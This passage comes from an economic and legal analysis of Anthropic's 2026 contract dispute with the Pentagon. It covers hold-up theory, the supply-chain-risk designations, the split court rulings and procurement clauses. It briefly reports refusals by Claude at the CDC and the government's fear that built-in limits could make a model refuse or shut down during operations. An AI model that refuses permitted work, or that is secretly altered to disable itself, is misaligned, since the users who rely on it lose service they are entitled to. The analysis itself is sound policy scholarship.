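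These private exchanges stayed polite, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude before setting the deadline. The public exchanges were much less friendly. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions, and Michael accused Amodei of having a "God-complex", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

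Talks continued after the deadline. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote in his "very close" email that he was also "running out of time". Anthropic received formal notice of its designation later that day. On 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that negotiations had resumed. Amodei described several days of productive conversations about work that respected the two limits and about a smooth transition if the two sides could not agree. Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million arrangement.

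Michael's email is good evidence that the remaining gap was small, because he wrote it while his own department was calling Anthropic a security threat. It is weaker evidence about which side had changed its position. Negotiators also say they are very close when they want the other side to sign. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

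### Who held up whom?

By Anthropic's account, its position resembled the printer's. The Pentagon accepted the limits, praised the model and expanded its use, then demanded different terms after Anthropic had made its investments. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, as the theory predicts for a supplier with something to lose. It refused to drop the last two, saying that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. In terms of the example, Anthropic would have lost more than 80 by making that concession.

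The Pentagon's account focuses on its dependence on Anthropic's software. Michael said that Anthropic's reported inquiry to Palantir about the Venezuela raid in early January had alarmed him. He imagined the software failing or refusing a request during the next operation, with troops at risk and no alternative. He took this concern to Hegseth, and it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". Anthropic has called its inquiry routine.

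Thayer likewise argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The concern is reasonable when an agency relies on a single supplier, since Anthropic, for example, could decline to supply its next model.

The dates fit the Pentagon's account less well. The Pentagon made its demand in September, about four months before the raid, so the raid can explain only why officials later became more insistent. Anthropic asked for no new restrictions, and it defended some old ones and loosened others. It also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, whereas a supplier exploiting its customer's dependence would be more likely to make switching difficult.

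A better argument for the Pentagon is that GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a customer buying something new may ask for new terms. Michael had also taken over the department's AI work only in August 2025, so he may have been objecting to his predecessors' bargain rather than exploiting anyone. He thought it absurd to sell AI to a military department and then stop the department from using it for military purposes.

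On the public evidence, the Pentagon reopened the bargain and Anthropic used its strong position to keep what it already had. The Pentagon's fear of a future hold-up was still reasonable, but the remedy for depending on one supplier is to find another, which Michael was already doing. "I need redundancy," he said, adding that he wanted to give every supplier exactly the same terms. The department could have had redundancy without uniform terms. The Next Web notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. This is a reason for some caution about his account, but it does not show that his worry was insincere.

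### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI renegotiated within days of signing and got better terms. According to thezvi, it began negotiating on Wednesday 25 February and signed on Friday. By Monday evening, after protests from customers and staff, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was announcing the changes. Altman admitted that the company had moved too fast.

OpenAI was in a much stronger position than a developer that has already spent its 60. Its models were not yet running on the classified networks, so it had probably invested little in deploying them there. The Pentagon had just given itself six months to replace the only model that was running on those networks. If the new deal had collapsed as well, the Pentagon would have had a serious problem.

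The protests may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position by making the original terms worse for it. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to a developer but the backlash does it 40 in harm. The developer would then rather leave than continue, and the agency can see this without hearing a threat. If an amendment reduces the harm to 5, the developer gains 15 and stays. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI threatened to withdraw, and the two sides may have agreed that they had drafted the first version badly. Renegotiation that repairs a contract neither side likes is not hold-up.

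The amendment did not satisfy everyone at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

OpenAI's advantage may not last. As it spends money on classified work, it will have more to lose, and the Pentagon will need it less once other models are running.

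### Why every new model reopens the bargain

Anthropic has to replace a deployed Claude model instead of updating it. Each time a replacement is due, Anthropic can attach new conditions or decline to supply the new model, and the agency can demand changes or keep the old version for a while.

Spreading the work over several versions gives the parties more occasions for dispute, but it can limit the damage from each one. Suppose the developer in the example builds four versions, spending 15 on each, and receives 25 for each with running costs of 5. After building a version, it can lose at most the 15 it has just spent, instead of 60. If the agency exploits it once, the developer can refuse to build the next version.

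The agency remains dependent on the developer because its analysts learn how one model behaves and its contractors build software around that model. Switching may become more expensive with each version, even as the developer's exposure stays small.

The Pentagon has had this problem with other equipment. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 government audit which found that the army and air force lacked the technical data rights they needed to change their maintenance plans for several weapon systems, including the F-22 fighter. This could leave the manufacturers as the only companies able to do later work. In August 2025, less than five months before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon published a guide to obtaining the rights it needs to maintain and upgrade AI systems, without the original developer if necessary.

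Such rights would make the agency more independent, but they would be a poor substitute for the next model, since the agency would still need the developer's researchers and computing power. They could also let the agency remove the refusals the developer trained into the model, so a developer that relies on those refusals should be wary of selling the right to modify it.

Klein and colleagues expect the two sides of a relationship like this to end up under one owner, because contracts usually become more expensive relative to ownership as an asset becomes more specialised to one user. Newspapers generally own their presses because they cannot wait for a printer, while book publishers can wait and generally do not own theirs. A military at war is more like a newspaper. But most of what goes into a model like Claude is useful to millions of other customers, so it would be wasteful for the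 Pentagon to build its own from scratch. It makes more sense for the department to own the specialised parts, such as its test questions and the software that connects a model to its databases. It could then use them with another supplier's model.

### Grievance and grudging work

Ordinary hold-up theory assumes that the parties care only about their future gains and losses. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract also shapes what people feel entitled to. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to will "shade", performing less well in ways the other side cannot easily punish. An aggrieved developer might send less experienced engineers or stop volunteering advice.

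This means the agency can lose by demanding a change that would otherwise benefit it. Suppose removing a limit is worth 15 to the agency, but the developer feels cheated of 40 and responds by shading, providing worse service that reduces the agency's payoff by half that amount, or 20. The agency ends up 5 worse off than if it had never asked.

Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea in experiments. Flexible contracts, which should have done better under the standard assumptions, caused significant shading, and rigid contracts caused much less. The participants seemed to accept terms set by competition beforehand, and resented mainly what happened within the discretion the contract left. This is an argument for rules, because if a contract requires "appropriate" oversight, each side can feel entitled to its own reading of the word and cheated when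 the other reads it differently.

A rule prevents this sort of grievance only while neither side tries to change it. Anthropic had worked under its two limits for about two years and seems to have regarded them as settled. The Pentagon felt entitled to use what it had bought in any lawful mission. Each side thought the other was taking something away from it. According to Albergotti, Michael was angry about the missile hypothetical almost three months before the deadline.

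There is no public evidence that Anthropic shaded. It kept supplying Claude and offered help with the transition. But the Pentagon feared an extreme form of shading, in which Anthropic might secretly alter its model. If officials believed that a resentful supplier was dangerous, forcing unwelcome terms on Anthropic would not have made them safer, because it would have given Anthropic more reason to resent them.

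### When a promise enforces itself

Courts are slow and often cannot see the evidence, so Klein and colleagues expect most firms to rely partly on a simpler sanction: a partner that behaves badly loses future business. Economists call an arrangement that depends on this a relational contract. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy set out the mathematics in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). In its simplest form, a party keeps its promise as long as

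*G* ≤ *δV* / (1 − *δ*),

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the promise now, *V* is what the relationship is worth to it in each later year, and *δ* is the value today of 1 received next year. The right-hand side is the discounted value of all the years it would lose.

Suppose the agency gains 30 a year from its developer and *δ* is 0.8. The future relationship is worth 120 to it. If breaking a limit would gain it 50, it keeps its word. But several things can change the answer:

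- If the officials in charge expect to leave soon and *δ* is only 0.5, the future is worth 30, and they break the limit.
- If another supplier offers nearly the same model, so that this one is worth only an extra 5 a year, the future is worth 20, and they break it.
- If the developer has a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected loss is 12, and they break it.

All three apply to some extent to the Pentagon. The last is probably the most serious for a developer that can't see how the agency uses its model, because the developer can't withdraw future business over a breach it never discovers. Relational contracting works much better against an open demand for new terms, which the developer and every other supplier can see.

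The same reasoning restrains developers. Trope explains that US officials report on a contractor's performance at least once a year, and that others consult those reports when awarding new work. When more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven, it declined. Google finished the contract, did not seek a follow-on, and won other defence and intelligence work over the next three years. If the customer allows it, a developer that dislikes the customer's plans can therefore leave at the end of a contract and keep much of the relationship.

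### Terms that reduce the risk

A contract can include a reopening clause, which lets either side ask for new terms after listed events, such as a new statute, a new class of model or the agency's need to use the model for missile defence. Without such an event, the terms hold until the contract ends. The list should exclude changes in the agency's own policy, or a memorandum like Hegseth's would be enough to reopen everything. The clause must also set out what happens if the talks fail. Keeping the old limits lets the developer negotiate without risking them, whereas putting the agency's proposal into effect would let the agency use the clause for hold-up legally.

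Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials 180 days to change their contracts, while Anthropic had three days between the meeting and the deadline. A fixed notice period of perhaps 90 days would give a developer time to consult its staff and an agency time to look for alternatives. It should also apply to changes in the developer's usage policy, since agencies need protection from sudden changes too. Notice does not by itself alter either side's bargaining power, but it makes an emergency harder to exploit.

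A wind-down period that requires the developer to continue service for six months after either side ends the contract would protect the agency from a sudden loss. In the earlier example, reducing the disruption from 90 to 20 would lower the most that the developer could extract from 120 to 50. Anthropic had already offered such help, so this should be one of the easier terms to agree on. The contract should state that the limits still apply during the wind-down, because the agency will then have no future business with the developer to protect. It should also require the agency to delete its copy afterwards.

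Suppose the agency pays the developer 60 for the sunk costs of the classified version when it is built, and the other 40 as that version runs. After the first payment, the developer has only 20 to gain by continuing. It will refuse any new terms that cost it more than that, so the agency can no longer push it into an overall loss. But the agency takes on more risk, since the developer might take the 60 and deliver a poor model. Paying in stages as the model passes tests would protect both sides better than one large payment.

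Klein and colleagues note that a publisher afraid of hold-up may pay for standby presses it would not otherwise need. The equivalent for an agency is to clear, test and connect a second supplier's model, which may do much the same work as the first. If the standby costs 25 and would save 80 in disruption, it pays for itself when the chance of losing the first model exceeds about 31 per cent. That threshold is lower if the standby also improves the agency's bargaining position. The Pentagon should probably have arranged a standby before it let one model become indispensable. But a second supplier also reduces what the agency loses by breaking its commitments to the first. A guaranteed minimum purchase from each would restore some of the developer's protection, though the agency might then pay for capacity it does not use.

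## Penalties from outside the contract

Staged payments, standby models and notice periods limit what either side can extract by threatening to end a deal. They offer much less protection against a customer that can damage the supplier's other business, as a government can.

### A threat larger than the contract

In the hold-up example, the developer had already spent 60 on a classified model and would gain 80 by finishing the contract, so it would accept new terms that cost it up to 80. Suppose the agency can also make the developer lose 500 elsewhere if it refuses, by shutting it out of work with other agencies and frightening its commercial customers. If the new terms cost *c*, the developer compares 80 − *c* with −500 and accepts whenever *c* is below 580.

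The usual protections barely change this. If the agency pays the first 60 in advance, the developer has 20 left to gain, and the highest cost it would accept falls only from 580 to 520. Even a developer with nothing to gain from the contract would accept terms costing up to 500.

The chance that a court will block the penalty matters much more. If the developer thinks the penalty has a one in four chance of surviving a lawsuit, the penalty's expected cost is 125, and the developer accepts terms costing up to 205. The threat can also keep suppliers away. The developer in the example expected a profit of 20 when it signed, so the contract would not have been worth signing if the chance of losing 500 was more than 4 per cent.

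Anthropic's potential losses are even larger relative to its contract than those in the example. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. These are the company's own estimates, and they measure revenue rather than profit, but the government offered no evidence against them.

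An agency may have reason to carry out such a threat even after the threat has failed. In the hold-up example, the agency is 120 worse off without the model. If punishing one developer persuades five others to give up their limits, and each concession is worth 30 to the agency, it gains 150, for a net gain of 30. Judge Lin thought the government had something like this in mind. She wrote that a public example works by deterring others, in this case presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

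### What the government threatened and did

Hegseth used two statutes to exclude Anthropic. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried that a global supply chain left military networks open to attack. The statute lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agency heads generally. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

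Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies waiting until afterwards.

Two other measures went much further than either statute. Trump's order covered every federal agency, including many with no part in defence. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the director of the housing finance regulator announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

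Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic would have applied to a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

The measures affected Anthropic's customers before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with questions and doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

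At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The other measures penalized refusal, but a developer facing such an order can no longer protect its limits by giving up the contract. Hegseth chose exclusion instead, so neither court had to decide whether the act gives the government this power.

### Dangerous and essential

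In one meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a security risk and as a supplier the country could not do without. The two claims can both be true. A hospital may depend on a drug from a manufacturer it distrusts, and that dependence gives it more reason to worry about the manufacturer.

The remedies conflict. If officials believed that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, forcing it to supply more of them would have increased that risk. Hegseth's announcement also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

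Later events made the alleged danger harder to believe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. Judge Lin noted that the government submitted no evidence explaining why it would collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

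### The California ruling

Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August covered the designation under section 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She relied mainly on the government's statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memorandum, in which he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

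Judge Lin also found that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A hearing could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could access a deployed model and disable it. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which had also found the Pentagon's procedure defective. That case concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

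Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The procedure was also faulty. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

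The government won on some points. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The challenge to the section 4713 exclusion went directly to the D.C. Circuit because the statute bars other courts from reviewing the exclusion. On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld it. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was the kind of risk the statute covers.

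The majority gave three main reasons. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

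The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It thought prompt notice after the decision and a fair opportunity to contest it were enough. On free speech, it accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

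Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Anthropic's favour. Reason reports that she concluded the statute did not authorise the government's action, so she did not need to reach the First Amendment question. This fits her remarks at the hearing in May, when, according to Axios, she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case has her arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, but this is almost certainly an error, since that argument would favour the government.

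### Why the courts disagreed

| | Section 3252, California | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Measures under review | Designation, presidential order and ban on contractors' dealings | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
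| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. One refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company that argues openly about a contract, while section 4713 refers to a "person", which plainly includes such a company. The difficult word in section 4713 is "manipulate", which on its own could cover almost any deliberate design choice, such as a lorry maker's decision to fit a speed limiter. Read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it suggests something hostile or hidden.

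Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The narrower reading seems better to me as a matter of ordinary language. But the majority's reading does not depend entirely on treating open restrictions as manipulation, because the majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future change to Claude's design.

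The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Judge Lin saw the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a fault that the company had promptly fixed, while the D.C. Circuit majority counted built-in refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military. The majority also saw a dispute over a military operation in what Judge Lin considered an unexplained question from one executive.

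Both courts relied on the timeline to explain the government's motive. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a $200 million agreement and acted against the company only when it refused the new term. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company untrustworthy, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position.

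The timing does not show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Michael's memorandum does not show this either, since it cites both Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence that it wanted to punish Anthropic, but most of that breadth came from the presidential order and the contractor ban, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing.

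Finally, the courts treated uncertainty about the model differently. Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The majority left it to the defence secretary to weigh the risks of such technology. Judge Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted some reason to think that Anthropic in particular would commit sabotage, since every supplier's model is a black box.

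### The rehearing petition

Anthropic's petition of 13 October argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit, and with Judge Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

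The full court had not announced a decision by early December. Until it acts, the exclusion under section 4713 and Judge Lin's ruling against the other measures both stand.

### The Pentagon's freedom to avoid a supplier

A customer does not have to prove that a supplier will betray it before going elsewhere, and an army that waited for proof of sabotage might not get it until a battle. Suppose an agency faces a one in 1,000 chance that a developer will tamper with a model, and that tampering would cause a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 100, so the agency should switch if switching costs 90, even though the developer is almost certainly honest.

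The law gives the Pentagon wide freedom to act on such doubts. Judge Lin cited a 1940 Supreme Court decision on the government's broad authority to choose its contractors, and her orders did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. When the government acts as a customer, courts also give it more latitude over a contractor's speech. They apply a balancing test that they first developed for public employees. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. The Pentagon would have had a much easier case if it had only ended its agreement with Anthropic.

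The government argued that ending the agreement would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside another contractor's product. Judge Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has formally barred. But the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and some versions of Claude might qualify. The Pentagon therefore had a reasonable argument for a measure covering subcontractors on its own systems.

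That argument does not apply to the government's other measures. Stopping a housing regulator or a boot manufacturer from using Claude does not make any weapon more reliable. The Notice & Comment blog reported that the appeals judges asked at the May hearing whether the Pentagon had less intrusive ways to end the relationship. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so not everyone with long experience of military needs shared the Pentagon's view.

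### Can a developer refuse and lose only the contract?

Under the California ruling, the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but it may not label a supplier an adversary for insisting on a limit or punish it for explaining the limit in public. A developer that insisted on a limit without publicizing it would have a weaker free speech claim, because it would have said little for the government to retaliate against. It could still rely on the parts of the ruling about notice and the meaning of section 3252.

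Under the D.C. Circuit ruling, refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential can help justify excluding the developer from all of the department's systems, including those that other contractors supply. Suppose 400 of the 500 penalty in the example came from measures like those Judge Lin blocked, and 100 from an exclusion that survives. The developer would then accept terms costing up to 180, down from 580 but still more than twice the original 80.

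The practical effect may be larger than the legal one, because a contractor that finds it troublesome to keep Claude out of its military work alone may drop it everywhere. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

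An agency that wants to exclude a supplier will presumably use section 4713, since that is the statute that worked. A developer might ask the agency to promise that a disagreement over terms will never lead to a designation. But such a promise would limit a sovereign power, so a court might refuse to enforce it unless the wording was unmistakable.

It would probably be more useful to write less intrusive measures into the contract, such as testing each new version, the right to keep an old one, and an orderly wind-down. The agency would then have to explain why the measures it had agreed to were not enough. This protection is modest, because the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model and the majority still upheld the exclusion.

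### When built-in limits count against the developer

Technical safeguards can restrain an agency without a lawsuit, but the D.C. Circuit ruling makes them legally risky. The majority treated the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the danger. It described how the company trains the model on written principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic had disclosed this training, so disclosure alone does not protect a developer.

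Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped it in California. OpenAI says it runs its own filters, and if so, it could not use that defence. A filter that blocked a request during an operation would also fit the statute's words "deny" and "disrupt" better than a written promise does.

OpenAI has avoided this problem so far because the Pentagon accepted its safeguards, not because the statute exempts them. If the two sides later disagreed about a filter, the Pentagon could cite the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. A developer that wants to keep control of its safeguards should therefore get the agency's written agreement to each kind of block and to what happens when one stops an urgent task. An agency that had tested and approved a block would find it harder to describe it as manipulation. Giving up all technical control would reduce the legal risk further but leave the developer with only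 contractual limits, and Anthropic's refusal to drop such limits led to its exclusion.

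## Rival suppliers, standard clauses and legislation

An agency has little reason to accept a developer's limits in writing if a rival will sell it a comparable model without them. How long those limits last therefore depends partly on what other developers do, and on whether the buyer or Congress sets the same terms for every developer.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers with equally good models both refuse to allow mass surveillance. They split the agency's business, worth 10, equally, so each earns 5. If only one allows it, that developer wins all the business but loses 2 because staff resign and customers leave, so it earns 8. If both allow it, they split the business again and each loses 2, so each earns 3.

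| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limit | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
| A drops its limit | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by dropping its limit (8 instead of 5 if B keeps its own limit, 3 instead of 0 if B drops it). B faces the same choice, so both drop their limits and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

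The table covers only the developers. Citizens also lose if the limit protected them from a harmful programme. If the limit hindered missile defence, the Pentagon could fairly say that competition had given it a better product.

A stronger reaction from staff and customers would change the result. If a developer always lost more than 5 by dropping the limit, it would keep the limit whatever its rival did. But the loss probably depends on the rival, because angry customers need a supplier they prefer to switch to. When OpenAI signed its agreement in February, a boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, as Tillipman notes. If Anthropic had accepted similar terms, those users would have had less reason to switch.

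Suppose that a developer loses 6 if it drops its limit alone, but only 2 if both do. Dropping alone now brings 4, less than the 5 each gets if both keep their limits, while keeping the limit alone still brings nothing. Each developer does best by copying the other, so both may keep their limits or both may drop them. With these figures, a developer should keep its limit only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will.

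A better model also helps a supplier keep its limit. If the agency would still give A business worth 4 after B had dropped its limit, A would not follow B, because dropping its own limit would bring only 3. Anthropic had this kind of advantage while Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the Pentagon could reduce it by admitting rivals.

Developers that expect to compete for years may hold back for fear of starting a race. Suppose each developer will keep its limit until the other drops one, and a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.8 today. Keeping the limits is then worth 25 to each developer over time (5 a year), while dropping first is worth 20 (8 now, then 3 a year). If a payoff of 1 next year is worth only 0.5 today, dropping first is worth 11 and keeping the limits is worth 10. This restraint also requires each developer to know what the other has agreed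 to, and most of the contracts are secret. Restraint is harder to maintain with more suppliers. If a developer has seven rivals and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its limit, the chance that all seven do is about 48 per cent.

The developers could agree to keep their limits, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on terms of sale. Antitrust concerns reportedly kept OpenAI from comparing terms with Anthropic. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI. If the Pentagon did so, no developer could win business by accepting weaker limits. But the Pentagon would choose the terms. Emil Michael also wanted identical terms for every supplier, but he wanted those terms to allow all lawful uses. Uniform terms could leave both developers with 5 or both with 3.

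### The Pentagon's standard language

Large buyers often save drafting time by writing a clause once and putting it into every contract. This also changes the developers' incentives, because a developer that insists on its own limit now earns nothing even if its rival insists too. The buyer still needs at least one capable supplier to sign, and if all of them refused, it would have to change the clause or go without.

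Hegseth ordered such a clause in an AI strategy memo, one of three memos the Pentagon issued on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a passage that R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" wording to every contract under which the department buys AI services. He also ordered the use of models without usage-policy constraints, a phrase that could cover a developer's filters as well as its contract terms. Tillipman quotes his reasoning from elsewhere in the memo, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

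The Pentagon seems to have achieved most of what Hegseth wanted from the contracts, though not visibly through a standard clause. A law firm's note on LexBlog said the department had not yet released the language, and no standard text appears to have become public by early December. The known wording varies. OpenAI's agreement allows "all lawful purposes", Google's reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", and the eight companies in the May announcement signed up "for lawful operational use". The instruction about usage policies has had less effect if OpenAI does keep full control of its safety stack.

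On 5 June, Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that missions depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

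Read literally, this wording is a bigger problem for OpenAI, which has its own filters, than for Anthropic, which cannot block anything once it has handed over Claude. The words about government approval may apply only to changes, or to blocking as well. If they apply to both, a filter that the agency has approved would be acceptable.

The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. Breaking Defense described the order as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* follows the text more closely, describing companies that repeatedly limit government use. A developer that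 refuses one clause in one negotiation could argue that it has shown no such pattern.

Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. Breaking Defense links these waivers to the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer with a much better model than its rivals may therefore be able to keep its limits on use without losing the agency as a customer, though each waiver would last at most a year.

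### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing catalogues for the whole government, proposed similar terms for its own contracts in a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It issued the draft on 6 March, a week after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation.

The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the ban did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Refusals trained into a model, such as Anthropic's, could therefore have stayed,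 while separate filters, such as OpenAI's classifiers, would have had to let lawful requests through.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor. It also points out a contradiction in the draft, since developers often make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably, and a supplier that removed those refusals might break the separate requirement for truthful outputs.

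The revision of 17 June dropped both terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. They attribute many of the changes to industry criticism. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also says the agency pulled back from a "sweeping license".

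The final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an exception to its own purchasing regulations that it can use before completing a formal rulemaking. The "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals have very probably gone, because *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not include their return among the changes since June. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, and a supplier has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails.

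The final clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This does not necessarily cancel a supplier's ban on surveillance, because a clause about protecting government data does not obviously conflict with such a ban. But if the June licence survived, an agency could get broad rights by writing a broad purpose into its order.

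The clause has limited reach into security work. The June version covered all contracts that GSA administers, which could include orders that security agencies place through GSA. It would not apply to agreements the Pentagon signs itself, such as those with OpenAI and Google.

GSA's process also let suppliers avoid part of the antitrust problem. American competition law generally allows rivals to lobby the government together, so they could all publicly object to the same clause without privately agreeing on what to sell. They had no comparable opportunity with Hegseth's memo.

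### Regulation by contract

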